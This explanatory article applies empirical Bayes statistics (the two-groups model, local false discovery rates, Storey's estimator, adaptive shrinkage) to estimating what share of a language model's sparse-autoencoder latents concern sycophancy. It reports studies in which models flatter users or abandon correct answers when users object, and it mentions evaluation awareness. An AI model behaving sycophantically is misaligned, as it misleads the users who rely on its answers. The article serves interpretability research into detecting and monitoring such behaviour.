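# Estimating how much of a model's representation is devoted to a given property

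## Features inside a language model and the question of how many concern a property

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, hold their internal state as long lists of numbers. Researchers can break these into thousands of simpler patterns, some of them easy to recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model has one pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for errors in code and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

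Finding a few such patterns does not show what share of a model's patterns relates to a property such as sycophancy or the model's awareness that someone is testing it. Geneticists faced the same kind of question when their instruments began to measure thousands of genes at once, only some of which were related to the disease under study. Statisticians answered with empirical Bayes methods, which use all the measurements together to estimate the fraction of genes involved without identifying which ones. No published study appears to have done the same for a behaviour of a language model, so this application is still a proposal, though results on related questions give some evidence about whether it would work.

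### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers.

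Single neurons, the units that each output one number, often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Counting it as a "citation neuron" would make little sense. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular mix of many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but they seldom interfere with each other because features are sparse. For example, few passages are both in Korean and full of citations.

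If that is right, one can try to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google release of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, use a form that comes down to three formulas. For an activation x:

Encoder: f = σ(E·x + b)

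Decoder: x̂ = D·f + c

Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₀

The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so most of f is zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its entry's direction, which is a column of D, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. For example, x̂ might be 6.2 times direction 311 plus 2.0 times direction 9,054 plus a dozen smaller terms. Training adjusts E, D, b, c and the thresholds to keep the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises a poor approximation. The second counts the non-zero entries in f, and λ sets how heavily that count weighs against the first term. Earlier SAEs penalised the total size of the entries instead of their number.

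McDougall and colleagues call the entries of the dictionary latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model represents. A latent may match a feature well, badly or not at all. Latents are what researchers can count, though there are real doubts about whether they are stable enough for this. Dictionaries vary widely in size. The SAEs in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) have 16,384 latents, with 10 to 20 active at a time. Those in *Qwen-Scope* have between about 32,000 and 128,000, and Templeton and colleagues' largest had about 34 million, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The examples below use 16,384 latents.

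### Turning a property into scores

Researchers cannot read sycophancy directly off an activation, so they define it with a contrast set, a collection of prompts or responses labelled as having the property or lacking it. For example, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) labels a response sycophantic when the model agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, even though it gives the right answer when the question comes without the user's opinion.

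Choosing responses to compare with sycophantic ones is harder than it looks. If the comparison responses all disagree with the user, latents for any kind of agreement will differ between the two sets, including agreement with users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore included genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct and the model endorses it. In the early layers of the models they studied, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity was about 0.07. The share of latents that concern sycophancy could therefore be quite different depending on whether the comparison is with disagreement or genuine agreement.

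Small imbalances between the prompts being compared can also distort the results. For *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built 450 pairs of prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks a question with answers A and B. The prompts in each pair differ only in their final letter, and the letter that agrees with the user is A in exactly half of the pairs, so a preference for the letter A cannot be mistaken for sycophancy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) made a looser comparison in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences to complete with the right person's name and compared the latents on its 61 failures with those on its 239 successes. The latent with the largest difference was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 sentences in which somebody handed over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of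 those. Switching the latent off did not help. Its association with failure in those sentences was far too strong to be chance, and no statistical correction would have removed it, but it reflected a word in the prompts more than anything general about failure.

Once the contrast set exists, the scoring is mechanical. One runs every response through the model and the SAE and records every latent. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, for instance, average each latent over all the tokens of a response and then take the difference between the two sides. (They keep only the latents with the most extreme differences, whereas an estimate of the share needs all of them.) A raw difference means little until one knows how much the latent varies anyway, so the next step is to divide by the expected chance variation:

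z = (a₁ − a₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here a₁ and a₀ are the latent's averages on the two sides, s₁ and s₀ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of responses. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies this formula, known as Welch's t, to individual units of language models. With hundreds of responses, the t-score is practically a z-score.

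Suppose a latent averages 0.30 on 450 sycophantic responses and 0.24 on 450 others, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in each group. Then z is 2.25. If the responses come in matched pairs, a more sensitive test is to take the difference within each pair and divide the average difference by its standard error. Much of a latent's variation comes from the subject under discussion, which cancels because both responses in a pair share it. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.20, z is about 6.4 for the same latent.

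The p-value is the probability that a null latent, one with no true relation to the property, would have a z-score at least this far from zero by chance. If the z-scores of null latents follow the standard normal distribution, a z-score of 2.25 has a p-value of about 0.02, and 5% of null latents score above 1.96 or below -1.96. There is serious doubt about whether they follow that distribution, but the assumption is good enough to show the next problem.

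### Large scores by chance

A p-value of 0.02 would be modest evidence for a single latent chosen in advance, but an SAE supplies thousands of latents that nobody chose in advance. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. If none of the 16,384 latents were related to sycophancy, about 819 would still have p-values under 0.05. About 44 would have z-scores beyond 3, and about one would have a z-score beyond 4. A researcher who sorted the latents by score and read the descriptions of the top twenty would very likely find a few that seemed to fit. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, warns that someone who looks for sentiment in a dictionary of 32,000 latents may find hundreds of apparent correlations, most of them false.

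The traditional remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each latent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about three in a million here and requires a z-score of nearly 4.7. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's method, a related correction that is slightly less strict, and 146 of their 24,576 latents passed.

That is 0.6% of the dictionary, but the number of latents that pass depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the model, so this percentage is not the share of latents that have something to do with failure. In an experiment of that size, the latent above, with a true difference of 0.06 and no pairing, would pass the threshold of 4.7 less than one time in a hundred. With four times as many responses, it would pass more than four times in ten, even though the model was the same. Strict thresholds are good at keeping false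 entries off a list, but they miss most of the latents whose differences are real but small.

### What the share is, and what it is not

A latent is null if its true average, over endless responses of each of the same two kinds, would be equal for both kinds, and relevant if it would differ. If m₀ of the m latents are null, the null share is π0 = m₀/m and the relevant share is π1 = 1 − π0. For example, if 819 of 16,384 latents are relevant, π1 is about 5%.

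"Relevant" means relevant to the contrast set, so the "keys" latent would count. The total, m, also has to be stated. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary never fired, and about 65% in their largest. Including such latents in m would lower the share because of how the SAE learned, so it seems better to count only latents that fire somewhere in the contrast set.

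The published measure closest to a relevant share is probably the "quirk-relevant feature fraction" in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which examines models that researchers have deliberately given odd habits, such as one concerning Italian food and another concerning military submarines. The paper compares the fraction with a noise floor rather than inferring it from the spread of all the scores. On prompts that touched on the trigger, the ordinary model without any quirk also exceeded the noise floor, unless the measurement was relative to a parent model. Prompts that mention a topic will activate latents for that topic, whatever the model's habits.

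The share of latents that are relevant can be estimated without identifying them, just as an anonymous survey can establish that a fifth of a school's pupils smoke without identifying any smoker. If 1,500 latents have p-values under 0.05 and chance accounts for at most about 819 of them, then roughly 680 or more must be relevant. Identifying the relevant latents is harder. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their analysis with five random seeds, the "keys" latent ranked first in only one run.

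The share also can't be inferred from how well a classifier can read the property from activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues could tell sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly: in the middle layers, a sycophantic response outscored a randomly chosen other response more than 97% of the time. A classifier could do this well whether the relevant latents number a handful or thousands. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a sycophancy classifier trained on SAE latents put large weights on a few of them and almost none on the rest. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a direction in a small Gemma model predicted whether a prompt was a test, but no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it, and most of the latents with large differences tracked formatting. Even the sycophancy classifier's few large weights don't prove that the share is small, because a classifier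 with a few good indicators gains little from a hundred weaker ones and may give them almost no weight.

When people ask how sycophantic a model is, they usually mean the fraction of inputs on which it behaves sycophantically. Sun and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma-2-9B abandoned a correct answer about 75% of the time when the user objected, against 58% for the version without chat training. Yang and colleagues found that, on questions of opinion, OLMo 3 sided with the user in 71.6% of its scored responses at the end of its initial training and 93.5% at the end of all training. These rates are shares of responses, not the share of latents that π1 measures. How often latents are active doesn't determine how many there are, since a single latent could be active in nine conversations out of ten while five hundred others are each active in one out of a thousand. Training could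 also raise the rate of sycophantic answers without changing π1, by strengthening the effect of latents that were already relevant.

### Why anyone would want the number

An estimate of how many latents concern a property can help judge how much a list of them leaves out. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects its sycophancy latents by searching Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents and their descriptions, for the word "sycophantic" and taking the top 50 for each model, a cutoff the researchers chose. If 1% of 16,384 latents were relevant, a list of 50 would cover at most about 30% of them. If 10% were relevant, it would cover at most about 3%. Anyone who plans to monitor or switch off the listed latents would want to know what share of the relevant ones the list covers.

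The other use of a relevant share is comparison. It might show whether one model or layer has more latents that bear on sycophancy than another, which lists of a fixed length cannot show. It might also show whether the number grows from one checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) to the next. Yang and colleagues call for monitoring representations during training, and a relevant share is one candidate measure.

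Researchers could reasonably want to measure something else, and there are four competing views about what that should be. The first is that the share itself is worth estimating, by treating all the z-scores as a mixture of a null group and a relevant group (the two-groups model). The second is that relevance has no sharp boundary, so researchers should estimate how relevant latents are rather than count the relevant ones. The third, represented by Enkhbayar's work, is that researchers should name the relevant latents and limit the expected fraction that are wrongly named. The fourth is that only latents that change the model's behaviour should count. This view draws on a mismatch described in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which is that researchers find latents by how they vary with a behaviour but then use them by altering them.

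## The view that the share can be estimated without naming the features

The first view is that the share itself is worth estimating. It rests on an idea that goes back to a problem the statistician Herbert Robbins presented at a symposium in Berkeley in 1950 and published in 1951.

### Robbins's compound decision problem

Suppose there are n cases, each with a hidden value θ of either +1 or −1. Each case gives one observation, y, which is θ plus standard normal noise. The task is to guess the θs with as few mistakes as possible. The obvious rule is to guess +1 when y is positive and −1 when it is negative. This rule is wrong 15.9% of the time, which is how often the noise is large enough to flip the sign. No other rule does better in the worst case, where the two values are equally common.

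Now suppose that most of the ys turn out to be positive. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, think it would be perverse to go on treating the two values as equally likely. If a fraction p of the cases are +1, the average of the ys should be about p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Robbins therefore estimated p from the average, ȳ:

p̂ = (ȳ + 1) / 2

He then put p̂ into Bayes' rule as though it were the true fraction. The new rule is to guess +1 whenever y is above −½·log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). If three quarters of the cases are +1, the cut-off moves from 0 to about −0.55, and the error rate falls from 15.9% to about 12.7%.

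Robbins was interested in the improved guesses, but the estimate of p matters more here. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 0.16 points with 100,000. The error rate for individual guesses stays at 12.7% however many cases there are, because each case has only one noisy observation. With enough cases, one can therefore estimate the share that are +1 almost exactly, even though about one in eight individual guesses is wrong.

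Robbins deliberately made this seem strange by choosing cases that could be as unrelated as a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, explains that statistically independent experiments can still be informative about each other. The butterfly's y is indirect evidence about the oyster's θ, because it is evidence about p, and p affects the best guess about θ. Koenker and Gu find these examples a little disingenuous, since the argument already assumes that the noise has the same form in every case and that the order of the cases does not matter. Those assumptions matter just as much when the cases are latents.

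Five years after the symposium, Robbins developed the idea into what he called empirical Bayes. Bayesian methods need a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before the observation comes in, and critics have always asked where it comes from. In empirical Bayes, it comes from the other cases. Robbins described this as an attempt to "lift ourselves by our own bootstraps", but a theorem supports it. If a rule guesses each θ from its own y in the same way, its average error over the actual cases equals the error a Bayesian would expect on a single case with the actual tally of θs as the prior. So if 75% of the cases are +1, the right prior is 75%, regardless of anyone's opinion. Likewise, the prior probability that a latent is null is π0.

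Using a single estimate of p ignores the uncertainty in it. According to *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026), Robbins knew that his rule was not the best possible and suggested that a fully Bayesian rule might do better. A fully Bayesian analysis helps someone who mainly wants the share because it gives a whole distribution for p, though it requires a prior for p.

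### The two-groups model

With latents, the hidden value is whether the latent is null or relevant, and the observation is its z-score. The standard model for this situation is the two-groups model. A good account comes from Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*. (Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once.)

In this model, each latent is null with probability π0 and relevant with probability π1. The z-scores of null latents have density f0(z) and those of relevant latents have density f1(z), where a density is the curve that a histogram would approach with endless latents and very narrow bars. The density of all the z-scores together is then a mixture:

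f(z) = π0·f0(z) + π1·f1(z)

Suppose we want the probability that a latent with a particular z-score is null. Take a narrow bar of the histogram, of width Δ, around that score. About m·Δ·f(z) of the m latents should fall in it, and about m·Δ·π0·f0(z) of them should be null. The ratio is the local false discovery rate:

local fdr(z) = π0·f0(z) / f(z)

This is Bayes' rule with the prior π0. The denominator is the smoothed histogram of all the scores, so the calculation doesn't require f1, the density for relevant latents. Nobody has to decide in advance how strongly a sycophancy latent should respond to sycophancy. Efron points out that f0 only has to be right as an average over the null latents, whose individual distributions can differ.

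The false discovery rate of a list follows from the same formula. If a researcher declares every latent with a z-score of at least z₀ relevant, the fraction of the list that is null should be

FDR(z₀) = ∫ π0·f0(z) dz / ∫ f(z) dz

with both integrals running from z₀ upwards. Since π0·f0(z) equals local fdr(z)·f(z), the top integral adds up the local fdr over the tail, weighted by how many latents have each score. Dividing by the bottom integral turns this into an average, so the FDR of a tail is the average local fdr of the latents in it. The local fdr usually falls as scores get more extreme, which means that a latent that only just makes the list is more likely to be null than the FDR of the list suggests. In the cancer data described below, the local fdr was about twice the tail FDR near the extremes.

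One can also add up the probabilities that latents are relevant. A latent with a local fdr of 0.54 contributes 0.46 to the total:

expected number of relevant latents = Σ (1 − local fdr(zᵢ))

Over the whole dictionary, this sum is on average m·∫(1 − π0·f0(z)/f(z))·f(z) dz, which equals m·(1 − π0), or m·π1. The total therefore just reflects the π0 used to compute it and can't serve as an independent check on the share. The sum is more useful over part of the histogram, for example to estimate how many relevant latents have z-scores between 2 and 3.

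All of this treats latents with the same z-score as interchangeable. *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (Wu, Weinstein and Blei, 2026) calls this assumption exchangeability and develops alternatives for data with more structure, such as measurements laid out on a map. The assumption is clearly not quite right for latents. If two latents with the same z-score are described as "flattery" and "cryptographic keys", most people would judge the first more likely to be non-null. Efron shows how much such knowledge can matter for an individual case. If the average gene has a 90% prior probability of being null but one gene has only a 50% probability, a local fdr of 0.40 becomes 0.069 for that gene. The share still makes sense when latents differ in this way, because π0 is then the average of the individual prior probabilities, so in this respect estimating the share requires less than naming its members.

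### The prostate cancer genes

Efron's main example compares gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. For each of 6,033 genes, Efron computes a two-sample t-statistic and converts it to a z-score. Comparing a latent's activity on sycophantic and other responses is much the same, with latents in place of genes and responses in place of men.

Efron estimated π0 at 0.93, which implies that about 422 genes differ between the two groups. The local fdr is near 1 for z-scores between −2 and 2 and falls low enough to be interesting only beyond about 3 in either direction. For example, the histogram bar from 3.1 to 3.3 contains 17 genes, and the expected number of null genes there is 2.68, so roughly one in six of the 17 is probably null. The smoothed estimate at that point is higher, at 0.24. Efron would report genes with a local fdr of at most 0.2, on the admittedly subjective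 grounds that much higher values would waste investigators' resources. Only 51 genes meet this cutoff, 26 with positive scores and 25 with negative ones.

That leaves about 370 genes that should differ but nobody can identify. Most of them have scores at which the local fdr is above 0.5, so reporting them would mean also reporting an even larger number of null genes. The average local fdr of a relevant gene was 0.68. Efron expected a repeat of the whole study to produce a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

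This is probably the best argument for estimating the share. If the latents for sycophancy were like these genes, a careful list would contain about an eighth of them, and a second team with a new contrast set would find a different eighth. Each team might conclude that sycophancy involves a few dozen latents when it involves several hundred. In *Comment*, a reply to Efron's paper, Cai (2008) calls the large scale of such problems a blessing, since with many scores one can estimate both π0 and f well.

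A study of breast tumours gives a larger contrast between the two approaches. The original researchers compared tumours from women with two different inherited mutations and, using a strict threshold, named only 9 to 11 genes whose activity differed. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical Significance for Genome-Wide Studies*, reanalysed 3,170 of the genes and estimated that at least 33% of them differed. They argue that researchers should report this proportion even if they cannot say exactly which genes differ. But the 33% may be much too high, because Efron found that the standard normal distribution fits the null genes in this study poorly.

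### Storey's and Efron's estimators

The simplest way to estimate π0 comes from Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*. If the null distribution is right, the p-values of null latents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of relevant latents tend to be close to 0. So if one picks a number λ, such as 0.5, most of the p-values above λ should belong to null latents. A fraction 1 − λ of all null latents should have p-values up there, which gives the estimate

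π̂0 = (number of p-values above λ) / (m·(1 − λ))

In the breast tumour study, for example, about 1,060 of the 3,170 p-values must have been above 0.5. Doubling this gives about 2,120 null genes, or 67%, and the remaining 33% is the estimate of π1.

If λ is 0, every p-value counts, so the estimate of π0 is always 1. If λ is very close to 1, few relevant latents are mistakenly counted as null, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on few p-values. Storey suggests resampling the p-values many times and choosing from a grid between 0 and 0.95 the λ that gives the smallest estimated error in the false discovery rate.

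The method is easy to apply to many datasets. *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing* reports estimates of π0, the share of null genes, for 1,188 sets of gene measurements. The estimates range from 0.02 to 0.999, and in 37% of the datasets, more than half of the genes appeared to respond to the experiment. The paper also uses π0 to check the quality of the p-values, which is sensible because the estimate depends on that quality.

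To get the local fdr one also needs f, the density of all the scores. Efron's program, called *locfdr*, fits it in a few steps:

1. Divide the range of z-scores into bins and count the scores in each. For the prostate data there were 49 bins of width 0.2.
2. Treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of independent events. For a bin centred at x, its average is m·Δ·f(x).
3. Assume that the logarithm of this average is a polynomial in x, here of degree seven, and find the coefficients that make the observed counts most probable. This is Poisson regression.
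4. Convert the fitted counts back into a smooth curve f̂, and divide π̂0·f0 by it.

A polynomial of degree two would make f̂ a normal curve. The higher powers allow heavier tails, where relevant latents should show up. Efron tested the program on simulated data with 1,500 scores, in which the true local fdr at z = 3 was 0.12. When he used the correct null distribution, the estimates were typically off by about 0.01.

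The fitted curve also provides an estimate of π0. Almost all latents with scores near z = 0 should be null, so the height of f̂ there should be about π0 times the height of f0. *Monotone false discovery rate* (Won, Lim and colleagues, 2013) describes Efron's two ways of using this. Central matching fits a normal curve to f̂ around zero. MLE fitting assumes that no relevant case has a score within some interval around zero, and chooses the null curve and π0 that make the scores in that interval most probable. When the null distribution is known to be standard normal, MLE fitting estimates π0 by dividing the fraction of all scores that fall in the interval by the probability that a null score would fall there. This is Storey's estimator in a different form, since a two-sided p-value above 0.5 is equivalent to a z-score between −0.67 and 0.67.

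### Why the scores alone do not settle the share

The z-scores provide information only about the mixture f, however many latents there are, and different combinations of π0, f0 and f1 can produce the same f.

Suppose part of the relevant group has z-scores that are distributed just like those of null latents. Then f1 = a·f0 + (1 − a)·h, where a is the size of that part and h is the density of the rest. Substituting this into the mixture gives

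f(z) = (π0 + a·π1)·f0(z) + (1 − a)·π1·h(z)

The right-hand side is also a two-groups model, with a smaller relevant share, (1 − a)·π1, and it fits any set of scores exactly as well as the original. One can also move null latents into the relevant group, until every latent is "relevant" and f1 is the same as f. Statisticians therefore say that the share is not identifiable. Even when f0 is known, the scores only set a minimum for π1. If f0 is unknown too, there is no minimum either, because one can move relevant latents of any kind into the null group by changing the shape of f0.

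Efron avoids this problem by assuming that most of the z-scores near 0 come from null cases, which he calls the zero assumption. In its strict form, no relevant case has a score near 0, and the estimate of π1 is then the smallest value that fits. He justifies the assumption by scientific context, since most genes probably have little to do with any one disease, and he supposes throughout that π0 is at least 0.90. A π0 that high also seems plausible for sycophancy, because many latents in a dictionary concern things like Korean text or HTTP requests. It is less safe to suppose this if the contrast set also differs in topic or formatting, since a large part of the dictionary might then respond.

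The zero assumption is never exactly true, and its failures push the estimate in one direction. A latent with a small true difference will often have a z-score near zero, where the method takes it for a null latent. Storey worked out the size of the error. With a large number of latents, π̂0 approaches

π0 + π1·(1 − g(λ)) / (1 − λ)

where g(λ) is the probability that a relevant latent has a p-value of at most λ. The added term can't be negative as long as relevant latents are at least as likely as null ones to have small p-values. The estimate of π0 is therefore too high on average, and the estimate of π1 too low.

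How far the estimate falls below the true share depends on the effects. In one of Storey's simulations, the true π1 was 10%, relevant cases had an average z-score of 2, and the tests were one-sided. The average estimate was 9.5%. Efron also ran a simulation with a true π1 of 10%, but with true effects that varied in size around 3. His two methods, which also had to estimate the null distribution, gave average estimates of 8% and 7%. *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate* describes simulations in which the bias essentially disappeared with enough tests when effects were strong, but persisted when they were weak.

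The share can be identified in principle under the stronger assumption that each z-score is a true effect plus standard normal noise. In that case, f determines the whole distribution of true effects, including the fraction that are exactly zero. Cai describes an estimator that uses Fourier analysis and converges on the right share as the number of scores grows, even when relevant cases are common. But true effects very close to zero produce almost the same z-scores as effects of exactly zero, so telling them apart might require an enormous number of latents.

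The estimate for the prostate data depends heavily on the assumptions. Rice and Spiegelhalter (2008), in *Comment*, another reply to Efron, fitted a different model to the same 6,033 scores. They assumed that the local fdr is exactly 1 in a central region and falls smoothly outside it. The fitted region extended about 1.8 standard deviations on either side. They estimated that 1.7% of the genes were relevant, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 2.5%, which amounts to about 100 genes, compared with Efron's 422. Yet their local fdr curves agreed closely with his, so the two analyses would identify much the same genes.

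Efron correctly calls π0 "the least important part of the two-groups model" for estimating the local fdr when most cases are null. Raising π0 from 0.93 to 0.98 raises the local fdr at any given score by only about 5%, but it lowers π1 from 7% to 2%. That difference is negligible for making a list of genes but important for estimating how much of a model's dictionary concerns sycophancy. It seems fairest to read the usual estimate of π1 as an approximate lower bound, provided the null distribution is right.

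### An invented example with 16,384 latents

This invented example gives an idea of how far the estimate can fall below the truth. Suppose 5% of an SAE's 16,384 latents, or 819, are relevant to sycophancy. The z-scores of null latents follow N(0,1), and those of relevant latents follow N(0,5), where the second number is the variance. One can think of a relevant latent's score as a true effect with variance 4 plus noise with variance 1. Some relevant latents therefore respond strongly to sycophancy, but many hardly respond.

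At z = 3, the null density is 0.00443 and the relevant density is 0.0725, so

local fdr(3) = (0.95 × 0.00443) / (0.95 × 0.00443 + 0.05 × 0.0725) ≈ 0.54

A latent with a z-score of 3 is thus slightly more likely to be null than relevant, even though its p-value is below 0.003. At z = 4, the local fdr is about 0.07. The average local fdr over a tail is lower than the local fdr at its edge. About 189 latents would score beyond 3 in either direction, and about 42 of those, or 22%, would be null.

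With Efron's local fdr threshold of 0.2, the cut-off is a z-score of about 3.6. About 95 latents would pass it, and about 89 of those would be relevant. That list would be reliable, but it would contain only 11% of the 819 relevant latents. About 515 of the 819 would have scores between −2 and 2, where the local fdr is roughly 0.9 or higher.

Storey's estimator with λ = 0.5 estimates the number of null latents by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. Half of the 15,565 null latents, or about 7,782, should have p-values above 0.5. So should about 194 of the 819 relevant ones, since 23.7% of scores from N(0,5) lie between −0.67 and 0.67. Doubling the total of about 7,977 gives an estimate of 15,953 null latents, which leaves 431 relevant latents, or 2.6%. The whole shortfall comes from the 194 relevant latents with high p-values, which the doubling counts as 388 null latents.

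The estimate also varies by chance. If the latents were independent, the count of 7,977 would have a standard deviation of about 64, so the standard error of the estimate would be about 128 latents, or 0.8 percentage points. Correlation between latents could make this error considerably larger. A typical 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 4.2% and miss the true value of 5%, because it accounts for chance but not for bias.

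A different λ does not help much:

| λ | Average estimate of π1 | Latents | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 375 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 431 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.7% | 450 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 452 | 2.3 |

No value of λ would bring the average above about 2.8%. At z = 0, the density of relevant latents is about 45% (1/√5) of the density of null latents, so up to 45% of the relevant group could be counted as null. That leaves 55% of the 5%, or about 2.8%. If researchers also had to estimate the width of the null distribution from the scores near zero, Efron's formulas would give only about 1.9%.

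The shortfall depends heavily on the assumption that many relevant latents have weak effects. If the relevant scores followed N(3,1) instead, the same estimator with λ = 0.5 would give 4.9% on average. Two models could therefore have the same relevant share but quite different estimates because one has more latents that respond weakly.

Very small shares are also hard to detect. If only 50 latents were relevant, the share would be 0.3%, and an estimate with a standard error of 0.8 points could not distinguish it from zero. Looking at the tails would work better in that case. If most of the 50 scored beyond 4, where about one null latent is expected, they would be easy to see and to name. Estimating the share is most useful when hundreds of latents are relevant and most of them are too weak to name.

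The estimate also depends less on the size of the experiment than a list does. Suppose the researchers in the original example collected four times as many responses. The true effects would double in units of chance variation, and the relevant scores would follow N(0,17). The number of relevant latents with a local fdr of at most 0.2 would rise from about 89 to about 325, while Storey's estimate would rise from 2.6% to 3.7%. The change in Storey's estimate is still sizeable, so anyone comparing two models would need to use the same number of responses for both.

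## The view that relevance comes in degrees and has no sharp boundary

In the invented example, 95% of the latents had no relation at all to sycophancy. On the second view, that assumption is false. If nearly every latent differs at least slightly between sycophantic and other responses, the true relevant share is close to 100%, and a large enough experiment would show it.

Statisticians made this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) quotes John Tukey's remark that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place", so it is foolish to ask whether they differ. Tukey thought it more meaningful to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to trust the sign of the observed difference. Similarly, *four types of errors* (2008) quotes a presentation in which Andrew Gelman says he has never made a Type 1 error (claiming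 a difference where there is none), because he has never studied two things that were exactly equal.

Gelman still thinks researchers make errors, but of a different kind. In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), he points out that when true effects are small compared with the noise, classical tests still produce confident claims, a large proportion of which are in the wrong direction. For example, if true effects follow a normal distribution with half the standard deviation of the noise, about 8% of z-scores fall beyond ±1.96, and about one in seven of those has the wrong sign.

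The argument seems to apply to latents because of how the encoder works. Suppose the average activation on sycophantic responses differs from the average on other responses by a vector d. The average input to latent i, before the threshold is applied, then differs by eᵢ·d, where eᵢ is that latent's row of the encoder matrix E. This difference is zero only if eᵢ and d are exactly perpendicular. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. A latent that never fires on either kind of response has an effect of exactly zero, but one that fires at all will probably fire slightly more often or more strongly on one kind.

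To see what this does to the estimated share, change the invented example so that no latent is exactly null. Measure a latent's effect as the difference between its two averages divided by its standard deviation. With 450 responses on each side, the standard error of this effect is about 0.067. Let the 819 relevant latents have effects with a standard deviation of 0.133, as before, and give the other 15,565 tiny effects with a standard deviation of 0.0067. Storey's estimator with λ = 0.5 would then give these averages:

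| Responses on each side | Average estimate of π1 |
|---|---|
| 450 | 3.0% |
| 4,500 | 8.0% |
| 45,000 | 30% |
| 450,000 | 69% |

The model and its latents are the same in every row. At 450 responses, the tiny effects hardly change the estimate, which was 2.6% without them. But collecting 45,000 responses from a language model is far easier than recruiting 45,000 patients, so this is a practical problem for latents.

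### Adaptive shrinkage

The alternative is to estimate the whole distribution of true effects and then compute whatever summary one wants from it. Stephens's method for this, adaptive shrinkage, takes two numbers for each case, an estimated effect b and its standard error s. It assumes that b equals the true effect β plus normal noise with standard deviation s. It also assumes that the distribution of true effects is unimodal, with its single peak at zero. In the simplest version, that distribution is a spike at exactly zero, with weight π0, plus many normal curves centred on zero. The density of an estimate b is then

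f(b) = π0·N(b; 0, s²) + Σₖ wₖ·N(b; 0, σₖ² + s²)

where N(b; 0, v) is the normal density with mean 0 and variance v. The widths σₖ form a fixed grid from very small to very large, so only the weights π0 and wₖ are unknown. The program finds the weights that make the observed estimates most probable, with a penalty that favours a large π0. Fixing the grid makes this a convex problem, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Stephens reports about 20 seconds for 100,000 cases on a laptop. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each true effect.

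The unimodal assumption mainly changes how the method treats scores near zero. Storey's and Efron's estimators treat almost all of them as null, which leaves a gap near zero in the implied distribution for the relevant group, as though many latents had moderate effects and hardly any had small ones. Stephens finds this gap implausible. He suggests, paraphrasing Tukey, that "large effects are rare, whereas small effects abound," and reasons that if an effect of zero is believable, one very near zero should be too.

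He tested the assumption on simulated sets of 1,000 effects, using distributions of six different shapes. When the true distribution was unimodal, adaptive shrinkage gave lower and more accurate estimates of π0 than the other methods, though its estimates still tended to be too high. The relevant effects in the original invented example have a unimodal distribution, so with enough latents, adaptive shrinkage should approach the true share of 5%, whereas Storey's estimator could not get above about 2.8%.

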